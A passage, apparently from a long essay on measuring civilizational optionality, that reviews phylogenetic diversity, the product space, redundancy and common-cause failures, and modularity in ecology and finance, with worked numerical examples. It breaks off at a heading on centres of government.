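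Some of the failures have identifiable causes. In the Sahara, the cheetah lives alongside a fairly close relative, a small desert cat. A method that maximizes branch length tends to keep only one of them, and if it drops the cheetah, the range of traits shrinks a lot. In New Guinea, many bats separated long ago but still have similar traits, so saving them all adds a lot of branch length but few new ways of life.

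Faith and three colleagues objected in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (Owen, Gumbs and colleagues, 2019). They argued that Faith's measure was meant to capture features of every kind, and that Mazel and colleagues had tested it on only a few ecological ones. They gave two examples of useful features that no ecologist would have put on such a list. A funnel-web spider's venom yielded a possible treatment for brain damage after strokes, and a substance in Tasmanian devil milk fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

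Their second objection concerned scale. If conservationists on each reef protect the corals that add the most to that reef's own tree, a species that is never a local priority can disappear from every reef. Among 94 threatened *Acropora* corals, 72 would have been chosen on at least one reef even with a small budget. One of the remaining 22 would have been saved only if 57 species were protected on every reef. Similarly, each country might sensibly protect the crafts or languages that are most distinctive at home, and some that are rare everywhere could still be lost.

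In *Reply to*, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) agreed that they had tested only some traits and noted that they had never called for conservationists to abandon the measure. Their local and global analyses had given similar scores, 15 and 21 percent. They described the spider and the marsupial as anecdotes, and said that the book chapter Owen and colleagues had cited as a test led them to only one empirical study.

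Owen and colleagues are right that four traits can't represent everything a species might offer. But nobody can measure "features of every kind", so a defender of the proxy can answer any failed test by pointing to features the researchers left out. Someone defending an index of civilizational optionality could give the same reply to bad results. A proxy for unknown benefits therefore needs to predict some benefits that people can check.

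#### Whether ancestry predicts uses

Molina-Venegas (2021) made that kind of check in *Maximum levels of global phylogenetic diversity efficiently capture plant services for humankind*, using a global review of plant-use records. Groups of plants with the greatest phylogenetic diversity captured significantly more of the recorded uses than random groups. This comes closer to option value than a comparison with body mass or diet, because the uses are benefits people obtained.

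The result has two limits. People who find a useful plant often search its relatives next, so the records partly reflect where people looked. The records also include only uses that people have already discovered. A more demanding test would choose plants using only what botanists knew in, say, 1900, and then count the uses discovered since.

Later work on plant chemistry is more mixed. *Beyond phylogeny* examined the Gentianales, the order that includes coffee, and found that phylogenetic diversity correlated strongly with how many compounds a group of plants contained and how different those compounds were, but weakly or not at all with how evenly the compounds were spread. It concluded that choosing species to maximize phylogenetic diversity was unlikely to maximize chemical diversity, and that researchers who care about chemistry should measure it directly.

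So ancestry is a useful guide on average but unreliable in particular cases. The measure would be even harder to apply to societies because, although languages have family trees, legal systems and technologies borrow freely from one another. Stirling likewise writes that differences among technologies form complex webs that don't reduce to branching trees.

Phylogenetic diversity estimates how much material people could draw on, such as a compound for a new drug, rather than how many ways the plants themselves could evolve. A civilization might hold an enormous archive of seeds, laws and technical designs and still be unable to use most of it, much as the old dam agency could not redirect its budget.

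### Nearby products and the Complexity Outlook Index

Economists have tried to estimate which new industries a country could develop. In 2007, César Hidalgo, Ricardo Hausmann and colleagues made a map of the world's traded goods, called the product space, which places two goods closer together the more often the same countries export both. Shirts are far from jet engines on this map but close to trousers if most countries that export shirts successfully also export trousers, presumably because the two garments need similar skills, machines and suppliers.

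The Complexity Outlook Index uses this map to score a country's prospects. It covers only the products that the country does not yet export competitively. For each one, an analyst multiplies how close it is to the country's present exports by how complex it is, and then adds up the results:

Outlook = Σ closeness × complexity

A product is complex if few countries export it and those countries export many other things. A country's closeness to a product is the share of the product's links on the map, weighted by strength, that lead to goods the country already exports. Suppose that medical pumps have a complexity of 1.5 and links of strength 0.6 to valves, 0.2 to plastics and 0.2 to toys, and that two countries don't yet make them. The first exports valves and plastics, so its closeness to pumps is 0.8 and pumps add 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to its score. The second exports only toys, so its closeness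 is 0.2 and pumps add 0.3. The first country is much better placed to start a pump industry.

The outlook score is the nearest thing economists have to K, the number of new phenotypes one step away in the models of evolvability. It passes the first test for a proxy, since trade statistics are available for most countries. There is also some evidence that it passes the second. Hidalgo and colleagues found that countries were more likely to move into products close to their present exports than into distant ones. Harvard's Growth Lab, which publishes the index, bases its growth forecasts partly on how easily a country can diversify further. But those forecasts also use the complexity of what the country already exports, so their accuracy wouldn't show that the outlook score had contributed much. They also predict growth, which isn't the same as a wide choice of futures.

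The index is a poor measure of a country's total options, which would have to include what the country can already do. A country that exported every product competitively would score zero, because it would have no products left to add. Complexity scores are also centred on zero, so the simplest products have negative scores, and being close to one of them lowers a country's total even though it is one more thing the country could make. Both properties make sense for an index that measures room to grow into advanced industries.

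The map also leaves out any product that nobody exports yet. A 1970 version would not have included smartphones, and Felin and colleagues' argument about the screwdriver suggests that later versions will have the same gap. The index can help a finance ministry choose among known industries for the next decade, and its narrowness matters little for that purpose.

### Banks that diversify and become alike

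A system can become less diverse because each of its members becomes more diverse. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and May, the ecologist who had studied random communities, applied this idea to finance in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, a 2011 article in *Nature*. According to Collins's summary of the article in *Banking as an ecosystem*, banks became more alike as they diversified.

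Suppose, for example, that two banks can each lend to homebuyers, shipping companies or both. In any year, each market has an 8 percent chance of a mild crash and a 2 percent chance of a severe one, independently of the other market. A bank with all its loans in one market fails if that market has either kind of crash. A bank with half its loans in each survives one mild crash, but fails if both markets crash mildly or if either crashes severely.

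| | Each bank specializes in a different market | Both banks split their loans equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversifying has more than halved each bank's own risk, but it has more than quadrupled the chance that both fail in the same year. The banks now have less response diversity because they react identically to a crash in shipping, while the specialists reacted differently. If the country needs at least one working bank, diversification has put it at greater risk.

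The result depends on the severe crashes. If a bank could always survive on half of its loans, a diversified bank would fail only when both markets crashed, which happens 1 percent of the time. Diversifying would then make each bank much safer without making joint failure any more likely. Whether banks are too similar therefore depends on the size of the losses they face, and a regulator cannot determine it just by comparing their portfolios.

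Incentives can make companies more alike than is good for the public. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that governments are likely to rescue banks that fail together, which gives each bank a reason to take the same risks as the rest. A bank also has little reason to consider how copying its competitors increases the danger to everyone else. The same incentives could lead companies in other industries to rely on the same few AI models.

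Haldane and May suggested that regulators might adopt diversity across the financial system as an objective. The physicist Neil Johnson objected in the same issue of *Nature* that nobody should base policy on an analogy without rigorous statistical tests. He compared doing so to flying in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* The economist Thomas Lux was more receptive and thought it essential to use what researchers already know about networks when studying risk in banking.

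Johnson's objection is fair to any policy that takes its numbers from an ecological model. But the point about similar banks doesn't depend on ecology, because it follows from arithmetic once the losses are large enough. The harder problem for regulators is that keeping banks different can require some of them to be less safe. In the example, a rule that made each bank specialize would reduce the chance of a total collapse from 4.6 percent to 1 percent but more than double each bank's own chance of failing.

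## Redundancy as spare capacity and substitutes

A regulator who doesn't want to force banks to specialize can instead add redundancy by requiring each bank to hold more capital than it needs in an ordinary year.

A hospital might have three forms of redundancy. A second generator of the same model is an identical copy. Savings are spare general capacity, because the hospital can spend them on fuel, nurses or a new roof. Surgical nurses who can also work in the emergency ward are an example of degeneracy, in which structurally different components do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others.

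### Why backups fail together

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), von Neumann was working out how to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produced.

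Redundancy can make total failure much less likely if the parts fail independently. Suppose a hospital has three backup generators, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each generator's failures have a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, that stops all three at once. The shared cause has probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The remaining failures are independent, and the chance that they stop all three together is 0.0095³, less than one in a million, which barely changes the total. Complete failure is therefore about 500 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

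| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5 percent shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A fourth generator would add almost no protection here. Reducing the shared causes from 5 percent to 1 percent, perhaps by buying fuel from two suppliers, would lower the chance of complete failure to about one in 10,000.

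Such common-cause failures have occurred in both aircraft and rockets. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had lost height and left the cloud. Downer reports that the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 exploded and cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket had an identical backup, so when a number grew too large for the software in 1996, both computers shut down.

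The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 affected far more organizations at once. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to its security program for Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers with other operating systems kept working. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. An airline with three check-in systems had no working backup if all three ran Windows with this program. LibreTexts' *Applying Redundancy to Software and Data* points out that three copies of one faulty program will probably give three identical wrong results.

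Anyone who counts a civilization's backups also needs to know how independent they are, which is hard to measure. American regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't test a part for that long. Instead they test components for shorter periods and multiply the failure probabilities, which works only if the failures are independent.

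Backups can also fail unnoticed. The rudder control on the Boeing 737 had a second slide that seldom moved, and in 1995 the regulator warned that this slide could break without anyone knowing, leaving the aircraft one failure from disaster. A skill that people stop practising can also fade without anyone noticing. Even a working backup needs a mechanism to detect the failure and switch over. Engineers can't keep adding backups for that mechanism, because each one would need another such mechanism.

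### Different parts with overlapping jobs

Degeneracy reduces the danger from shared causes because different parts are less likely to have the same weakness. It also lets spare capacity move to where people need it. Suppose a hospital has four wards that each need 7 hours of nursing a day, and four nurses who each work 10 hours and know two wards. It could arrange their skills in two ways:

- **Identical pairs.** Two nurses know emergency and surgery, and two know maternity and the children's ward.
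- **Overlapping skills.** One nurse knows emergency and surgery, one surgery and maternity, one maternity and the children's ward, and one the children's ward and emergency.

Both arrangements have the same number of nurses, and two nurses know each ward. Then an accident raises the emergency ward's needs to 16 hours. With identical pairs, emergency and surgery together need 23 hours but have only 20, while the other two nurses have 6 hours to spare and can't help. With overlapping skills, every ward gets the hours it needs. The children's nurse spends 6 hours in emergency, the maternity nurse covers 3 hours in the children's ward, and the surgery nurse covers all of surgery.

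The overlapping team is also better prepared for new kinds of work. If the hospital wants to open an emergency unit for children, one nurse on that team already knows both emergency care and children's care, while nobody in the identical pairs knows both.

Whitacre and Axel Bender tested this idea in a computer simulation. Their artificial organism had 16 genes and 8 traits. Each gene made a protein that could do 10 units of work, divided between up to two traits. In the redundant version, the genes came in groups of identical copies. In the degenerate version, any two genes could share only some of their traits. Both versions started with the same fitness and four proteins able to work on each trait.

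The program then deleted genes, and after each deletion the remaining proteins shifted to whatever functions the organism was short of. A deletion counted as harmless if fitness stayed within 5 percent of its original level. The program could thus trace a neutral network like those in the RNA studies. Whitacre and Bender measured evolvability as the number of different phenotypes that one further deletion could produce from anywhere on that network.

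After 300,000 steps, the degenerate organism had about 660 workable genotypes and the redundant one about 280. The difference in evolvability was much larger, with the degenerate organism able to reach about 1,900 new phenotypes and the redundant one 90. Adding spare genes made both more robust but greatly increased evolvability only in the degenerate one. Degenerate organisms could reach far more phenotypes even when the neutral networks were similar in size, so network size didn't explain the gap.

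These results support the claim about robustness better than the claim about innovation. Every mutation in the model removed a gene, so nothing could acquire a new function. All 1,900 phenotypes counted as new fell short of the required fitness. Whitacre and Bender regard this variety as a precondition for innovation, since a form that fails in one environment might succeed in another, but they did not simulate such a success. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because losing any one of several identical genes has the same effect.

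In *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) applied nearly the same model to a fleet of vehicles that could each do two kinds of task. Fleets with overlapping abilities were at least ten times as evolvable as fleets of identical groups. The reasoning therefore isn't limited to genes, but this result is hardly independent evidence, because the model mainly replaces genes with vehicles. Nobody has run a comparable test on real hospitals or ministries.

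### Measuring the reserve in a network

The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz developed a way to measure redundancy from flows, such as the food energy that passes between species. Two of his quantities, capacity and ascendency, have the same formulas as zu Castell and Schrenk's potential and connectedness, with energy or goods in place of information. Two more measures follow from them:

Reserve = capacity − ascendency

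α = ascendency / capacity

Ascendency is the organized part of the flow. It is high when knowing where something came from makes it easy to predict where it will go. The reserve, which Ulanowicz called overhead, is high when the same goods can take several routes.

Suppose that a port sends 100 tonnes of food a day to a city, and that all of it passes through a depot on the way. The total flow is 200, because each tonne moves twice. With base-2 logarithms, the measures are:

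| Routes | Total flow | Ascendency | Reserve | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One depot | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Two depots, with 90 and 10 tonnes | 200 | 200 | 94 | 0.68 |
| Two depots, with 50 tonnes each | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 |

The second depot adds reserve, and adds the most when the two depots share the work equally. But this reserve is not the same as spare capacity. If each depot can handle at most 60 tonnes, closing one still leaves the city 40 tonnes short. If the city instead sends everything through one depot and keeps the second empty but ready, the formula gives a reserve of 0, because it includes only goods that are moving. It also treats two routes that cross the same bridge as if they were independent.

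Kharrazi, Fath and Katzmair (2016), in *Advancing Empirical Approaches to the Concept of Resilience*, call the two sides of the balance efficiency and redundancy. A network with too little redundancy may collapse under stress, while one with too much may be too incoherent to grow. They calculate a network's robustness as −α log α, which is 0 when α is 0 or 1 and highest in between.

Ulanowicz and several co-authors went further in 2009 and claimed that there is a best balance. They argued that food webs cluster around an α of about 0.46 and that other networks should aim for the same value. Some of them and the economist Bernard Lietaer applied the idea to banking and argued that an economy with only one kind of money is too efficient to be safe. Kharrazi and colleagues list further applications to economic systems, river basins, irrigation and trade in "virtual water", the water used to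 make traded goods.

The evidence for 0.46 is thin because it comes from a limited collection of mapped food webs, and a food web can last without having the best possible balance. Ulanowicz and his co-authors also chose the shape of the curve. The plain formula, −α log α, peaks at about 0.37 whatever the data, and they moved the peak to 0.46 by raising α to the power of about 1.29.

That choice can change the recommended number of depots. If the port uses *n* equal depots, α is 1 / (1 + log₂ n), which is 0.5 for two depots and 0.39 for three. Three depots score highest under the plain formula, and two under the adjusted one. Neither formula includes the price of a depot or the chance that one will close.

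Kharrazi and colleagues make the more general criticism that the method quantifies the trade-off between efficiency and redundancy well but provides no standard for choosing the best balance. Researchers have suggested copying nature or using historical data, and Kharrazi and colleagues think the best balance may vary with a system's environment, stage of development and stresses. The ratio is therefore more useful for tracking whether one trade network is becoming leaner than for judging whether a civilization has enough reserve.

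### Overlapping agencies and extra guards

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap, which governments often treat as waste, can make an administration more reliable and better at noticing its mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about American military purchasing, illustrates the gain in reliability with a process of 100 steps. If each step works 99 percent of the time and none has a backup, the whole process works 36.6 percent of the time. Giving every step one independent backup would raise this to about 99 percent. Landau concluded that the cost is often manageable, because a modest increase in redundancy brings a very large increase in reliability.

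His point about mistakes is more interesting for optionality. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If only one agency forecasts floods, nobody can check its forecast against another. The 2022 post gives rockets as an example. The American defence department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch, and it became clear that a launch could cost under $100 million only when SpaceX built a rival rocket.

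Landau borrowed his arithmetic from machines, whose parts don't know that they have backups. People do. The political scientist Scott Sagan took up this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure in three ways:

- **Common-mode error.** One cause can defeat the whole force. Each new guard, for example, is another person who might secretly be working for the attackers.
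- **Social shirking.** Each guard may become less vigilant because others are watching too.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer may take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn replied that these mechanisms are plausible but that nobody knows how strong they are. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies every guard's chance by 0.85. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

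| Guards | Subtracting 15 points | Multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The force becomes useless at six guards in Sagan's version, while in Bunn's its effectiveness levels off and then declines slowly. Bunn thinks his version is more plausible because many sites employ large forces, and people experienced in guarding them evidently don't expect a collapse. He also gives reasons why adding guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. It would also have enough people to ensure that nobody does a critical job alone, which makes a traitor less dangerous.

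Bunn accepts that guards are not independent components, and adds that a site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, train them less or check their backgrounds less carefully. He proposes settling the matter with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. But a simulation can show only that a mechanism could work, not how strong it is at real sites, which was Bunn's question.

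Unlike guards, agencies have policies of their own. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to one task. Using several agencies can help when their aims differ from the politician's. It helps less if even one agency wants nearly the same thing as the politician, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. Overlap can also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that does it badly.

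Some of the burden of redundancy may fall on the public. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues linked overlapping bureaucracy to higher compliance costs in partnerships between the Chinese government and private contractors.

Landau's case is therefore strongest for agencies that use different methods and can check one another's results, such as two flood forecasters with different models. It is weakest for offices that follow the same manual, because a mistake in the manual affects all of them and each can assume that another will catch it.

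### When redundancy keeps options open

A reserve adds to optionality if people can put it to new uses. A hospital's second generator can do only what the first one did, so it protects the hospital's present arrangement. The hospital's savings could pay for a generator or for a clinic in another town. One test is whether a reserve would still be useful if people abandoned the arrangement it supports. A spare part for a coal power station would be nearly worthless in a country that had given up coal, but the station's engineers and grid connection would still be useful.

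Dedicated backups can still help indirectly by giving people time to consider alternatives. A generator that keeps a hospital running for three days gives its managers three days to think of something better, while a society that is always repairing breakdowns has little time to do so. But the time helps only people who are free to use it, and a backup may remove the pressure to change anything.

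Rules can turn a general reserve into a dedicated one. Land has many uses, but the sheep farmers in New South Wales held leases that allowed only grazing, so their land was of little help when wool prices fell. A pension fund that may buy only government bonds is similarly restricted. An inventory of a civilization's reserves would therefore have to record both their size and what their owners are allowed to do with them.

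The effect of a reserve also depends on who controls it. A government can spend its savings on an army that suppresses demands for elections, which gives the government more choices and everyone else fewer.

### What slack costs, and why competition removes it

Spare capacity costs money every year but helps only in some years. Suppose two firms each earn 5 million a year before paying for any reserve. One spends 3 million a year on spare equipment and stock, which leaves 2 million, while the other spends nothing. A crisis comes once every 20 years on average. It costs the firm without reserves 80 million, or an average of 4 million a year, and costs the firm with reserves nothing. Over the long run, the firm with reserves earns 2 million a year and the other earns 1 million.

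Slack is worth having in this example, but the prepared firm may not survive long enough to benefit from it. In 19 years out of 20, the lean firm makes two and a half times as much profit, which it can use to cut prices or buy its rival. The chance of ten years without a crisis is about 60 percent, so the lean firm will probably look like the better business for a whole decade. Investors who judge managers on a few years' results will prefer it, and if the government would rescue the firm in a crisis, the lean strategy really is more profitable for its owners.

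A firm's slack also helps people who don't pay for it. When a flour mill with spare capacity keeps running through a shortage, the whole town eats, but in ordinary years customers buy from the cheapest mill. Firms therefore tend to hold less slack than would be best for everyone, even when their managers understand the risk.

Governments can correct this by requiring every firm to hold a reserve, so that no firm gains by dropping it. Members of the International Energy Agency, for example, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Inspectors can measure oil in a tank much more easily than a workforce's ability to switch trades or a factory's ability to switch products, so rules tend to favour dedicated backups over the reserves that keep the most options open.

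## Modularity as the separation of parts

Modularity is the division of a system into parts with many links inside each part and few between them. For example, a town that keeps its emergency grain beside its main granary can lose both in one fire, but if it keeps the emergency grain across the river, a fire on one bank won't reach the other.

### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora first builds groups of ten parts that hold together. He then joins ten of these into a larger group, and ten of the larger groups into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

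Suppose each man has a 1 percent chance of getting a call while adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora needs only ten steps in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but he made a mistake in combining his figures. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for an engineering course at MIT, gives a corrected calculation. Let p be the chance of an interruption and S(k) the average number of steps needed to assemble k parts. To attach the last part, a watchmaker must first assemble the other k − 1, and he will need 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so

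S(k) = [S(k − 1) + 1] / (1 − p)

Starting from S(0) = 0, this gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each group of ten and makes 111 groups per watch, for a total of 1,174 steps, so he works 1,973 times as fast as Tempus. By the same formula, the size of this advantage depends on how often the telephone interrupts the work.

| Chance of a call per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Hora's advantage |
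|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 times |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 times |

When nobody interrupts them, Hora is slower than Tempus because he has 110 extra joins to make. A long calm period would therefore favour Tempus, much as it favours a firm without reserves.

Simon warned against taking his number seriously as an estimate for evolution. His more modest conclusion was that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Saltzer's notes add drawbacks that Simon left out. A system built in levels may need more components, the right way to divide it may be hard to find among thousands of plausible ones, and the result may be hard to adapt to different circumstances. The last drawback matters most for optionality. Hora's groups all belong to one design, so if his customers start asking for clocks, his method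 helps only if some of the groups also fit a clock.

### Scoring how separate the parts are

The usual score for modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. An analyst divides a network into modules and calculates

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

where L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside a module, and d is the number of link ends attached to the module's members. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The second is the share that would lie there if the same link ends met at random.

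Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in total, three inside each triangle and one between them. Each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends, six from its own links and one from the link to the other triangle. With each triangle as a module, Q is therefore 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. With all six points in one module, Q is 0. Newman and Girvan write that networks with clear modules usually have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7.

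They tried their method on a university karate club that Wayne Zachary observed in the early 1970s. The club split in two after a dispute over fees. Using only the friendships from before the split, one version of the method put 33 of the 34 members in the faction they later joined, and another placed all 34 correctly. Dividing the club in two gave a Q of about 0.4. So the structure of a network can indicate where it will split, at least in one small club. Most of the measures borrowed from ecology have not done this.

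Q has several defects as a measure for whole societies. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, calculate that a connected network with L links can score at most about 1 − 2/√L. This maximum is 0.8 for 100 links and 0.98 for 10,000, so a growing economy could score higher without its regions becoming more separate. Random networks can also score high by chance. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes a correction that subtracts the average score of comparable random networks and divides the result by the difference between the maximum and that average.

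The resolution limit is harder to correct. Fortunato and Barthélemy imagine 30 groups of five people arranged in a ring. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so a program that looks for the highest score will report 15 modules instead of 30. In general, it can miss a module with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links in the network. In a trade network with 20,000 links, it could merge a tight cluster of fewer than 100 internal links with its neighbour.

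Many different divisions can also score almost equally well. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that merging two of 20 equal modules lowers Q by at most 0.005, and that there are at least 2¹⁹ (about half a million) ways of grouping the 20. In the real metabolic networks it examines, high-scoring divisions put different components in the largest modules. To place a firebreak between modules, a government would need to know which components belong to each.

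Q also describes only one network of links, and damage may spread through a different one. Two countries that trade very little may still run the same software or breathe the same polluted air. *Modularity and the Spread of Perturbations in Complex Dynamical Systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) proposes defining modules by how they limit the spread of disturbances. This is closer to what a planner wants to know, but it requires a model of how disturbances move through the system.

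### Mites and springtails

Ecologists began to suggest in the 1970s that modules keep damage from spreading, but Sales-Pardo (2017) writes in *The Importance of Being Modular* that they lacked experimental evidence for decades.

In Huffaker's experiment, barriers let predator and prey mites persist. Without the barriers, their numbers had swung more and more widely. Holling explains that when a local population died out by chance, mites from elsewhere could resettle the patch, so the system also depended on the remaining links between patches.

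*Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz and colleagues, 2017) tested modularity itself in an experiment with springtails, tiny wingless animals that live in soil. An earlier report on the project, *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), describes the design. Hundreds of springtails moved freely between connected patches. The researchers drastically reduced the population of one patch and used image recognition to count the animals in the others before and after. Patches in the same module as the damaged one lost more animals than patches the same number of steps away in other modules, so the module boundary gave protection beyond the effect of distance.

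It is less clear whether this protection has a drawback. The 2014 report compared networks of equal size and found no trend in the number of animals as modularity rose. In 2017 the team analyzed a mathematical model of the system, in which more modular networks held fewer animals when nothing went wrong, but even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection to outweigh that loss. The loss, which comes from the model, resembles Hora's extra joins.

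However, *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* found that links between patches helped springtails of the same species avoid extinction. Both results can hold because the animals carry the effects of a local loss with them when they move, but they can also resettle a patch that drought has emptied.

The arrangement of links may matter more than their number. *Interaction strength promotes robustness against cascading effects in mutualistic networks* simulated damage spreading among species that benefit one another, such as plants and their pollinators. Damage took longer to reach every species in more modular networks, but the proportion of possible links that existed made no difference.

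### How networks evolve modules

Modules might also help a system produce something new, because one part can change without disturbing the rest. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005 by evolving simulated electronic circuits with four inputs, a, b, c and d. One goal was to detect whether a differed from b *and* c differed from d. The other goal replaced *and* with *or*. Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the answers.

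When the goal stayed fixed, evolution produced circuits that worked but had no clear modules. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the two goals every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate module for each comparison and another part to combine the results. After each switch only the combining part had to change, so the population adapted within a few generations. Goals that changed at random, without shared subgoals, did not generally produce modules.

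Environments can differ from place to place as well as over time. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009), simulated populations of networks evolved in several places, each with a different goal built from the same subgoals. When no local population died out, the networks became highly specialized and non-modular. When local populations sometimes died out and migrants replaced them, modular networks evolved, presumably because the migrants had to adapt quickly to a new goal.

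In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found another way that modularity can evolve. They evolved artificial neural networks, programs made of simple connected units, to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of a small image, a task that never changed. When the program selected for performance alone, the final networks had a typical Q of about 0.18. When it also penalized connections, Q rose to about 0.42, and the networks later adapted faster to a related task. This adaptability was a by-product of the penalty on connections, since the program did not select for it.

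If something similar holds for economies, expensive transport and communication once kept regions fairly separate without anyone planning it. Cheaper transport and communication would then have removed some of that modularity, and people who want it back would have to restore it deliberately.

These experiments only support the claim that modules keep options open when new problems are made up of familiar ones. Kashtan and Alon's circuits adapted quickly because each new goal recombined problems they had already solved. A society with separate agencies for roads, water and health can probably reorganize them to deal with a flood unlike any it has seen, but having separate agencies may not help with a problem that none of their skills fit.

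The modularity of a surviving ecosystem is also poor evidence that modularity helped it survive. In *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, Gilarranz (2020) found that networks of habitat patches become modular simply because the patches are unevenly spread and animals move between nearby ones.

### Small and large losses among banks

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, models banks that owe money to one another and cannot fully repay if they suffer a large enough loss. When losses are small, dense links make the system more stable because many creditors share the damage. When losses exceed a certain size, the same links spread the damage to everyone, and a network of weakly connected groups is more stable.

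A simplified example has the same pattern. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of up to 10 million. One makes a bad investment, absorbs what it can, and passes the rest in equal shares to the banks that lent to it. Any bank that loses more than 10 million fails, and depositors bear any losses the banks can't absorb. The table compares one network, in which every bank has lent to every other, with two separate groups of five.

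| Initial loss | Failures in one network of ten | Failures in two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 | 1 |
| 80 million | 1 | 5 |
| 200 million | 10 | 5 |

After a loss of 80 million, the first bank passes on 70 million to its creditors. If it has nine creditors, each loses about 7.8 million and survives, but with only four, each loses 17.5 million and fails. After a loss of 200 million, even with nine creditors, each loses over 21 million, and only the group with no link to the first bank survives.

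Having fewer links would not help by itself. If the ten banks form a ring in which each has borrowed only from the next, a loss of 80 million passes from bank to bank, shrinking by 10 million each time, and seven fail. Acemoglu and his co-authors likewise found that the ring is the least stable arrangement when shocks are small.

If losses of 80 million are ten times as common as losses of 200 million, eleven shocks in that proportion cause 20 bank failures in the single network and 55 in the two groups. The single network does much better on average, but it is also the only one that ever loses every bank. The average might be the right guide for a country that can borrow abroad after a crash. A planet-wide civilization has nowhere else to borrow from, so losing all ten banks at once is far worse for it than losing five twice. It therefore has a reason to accept more frequent failures in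 exchange for separation, though we can't determine from the model how many more.

### Many centres of government

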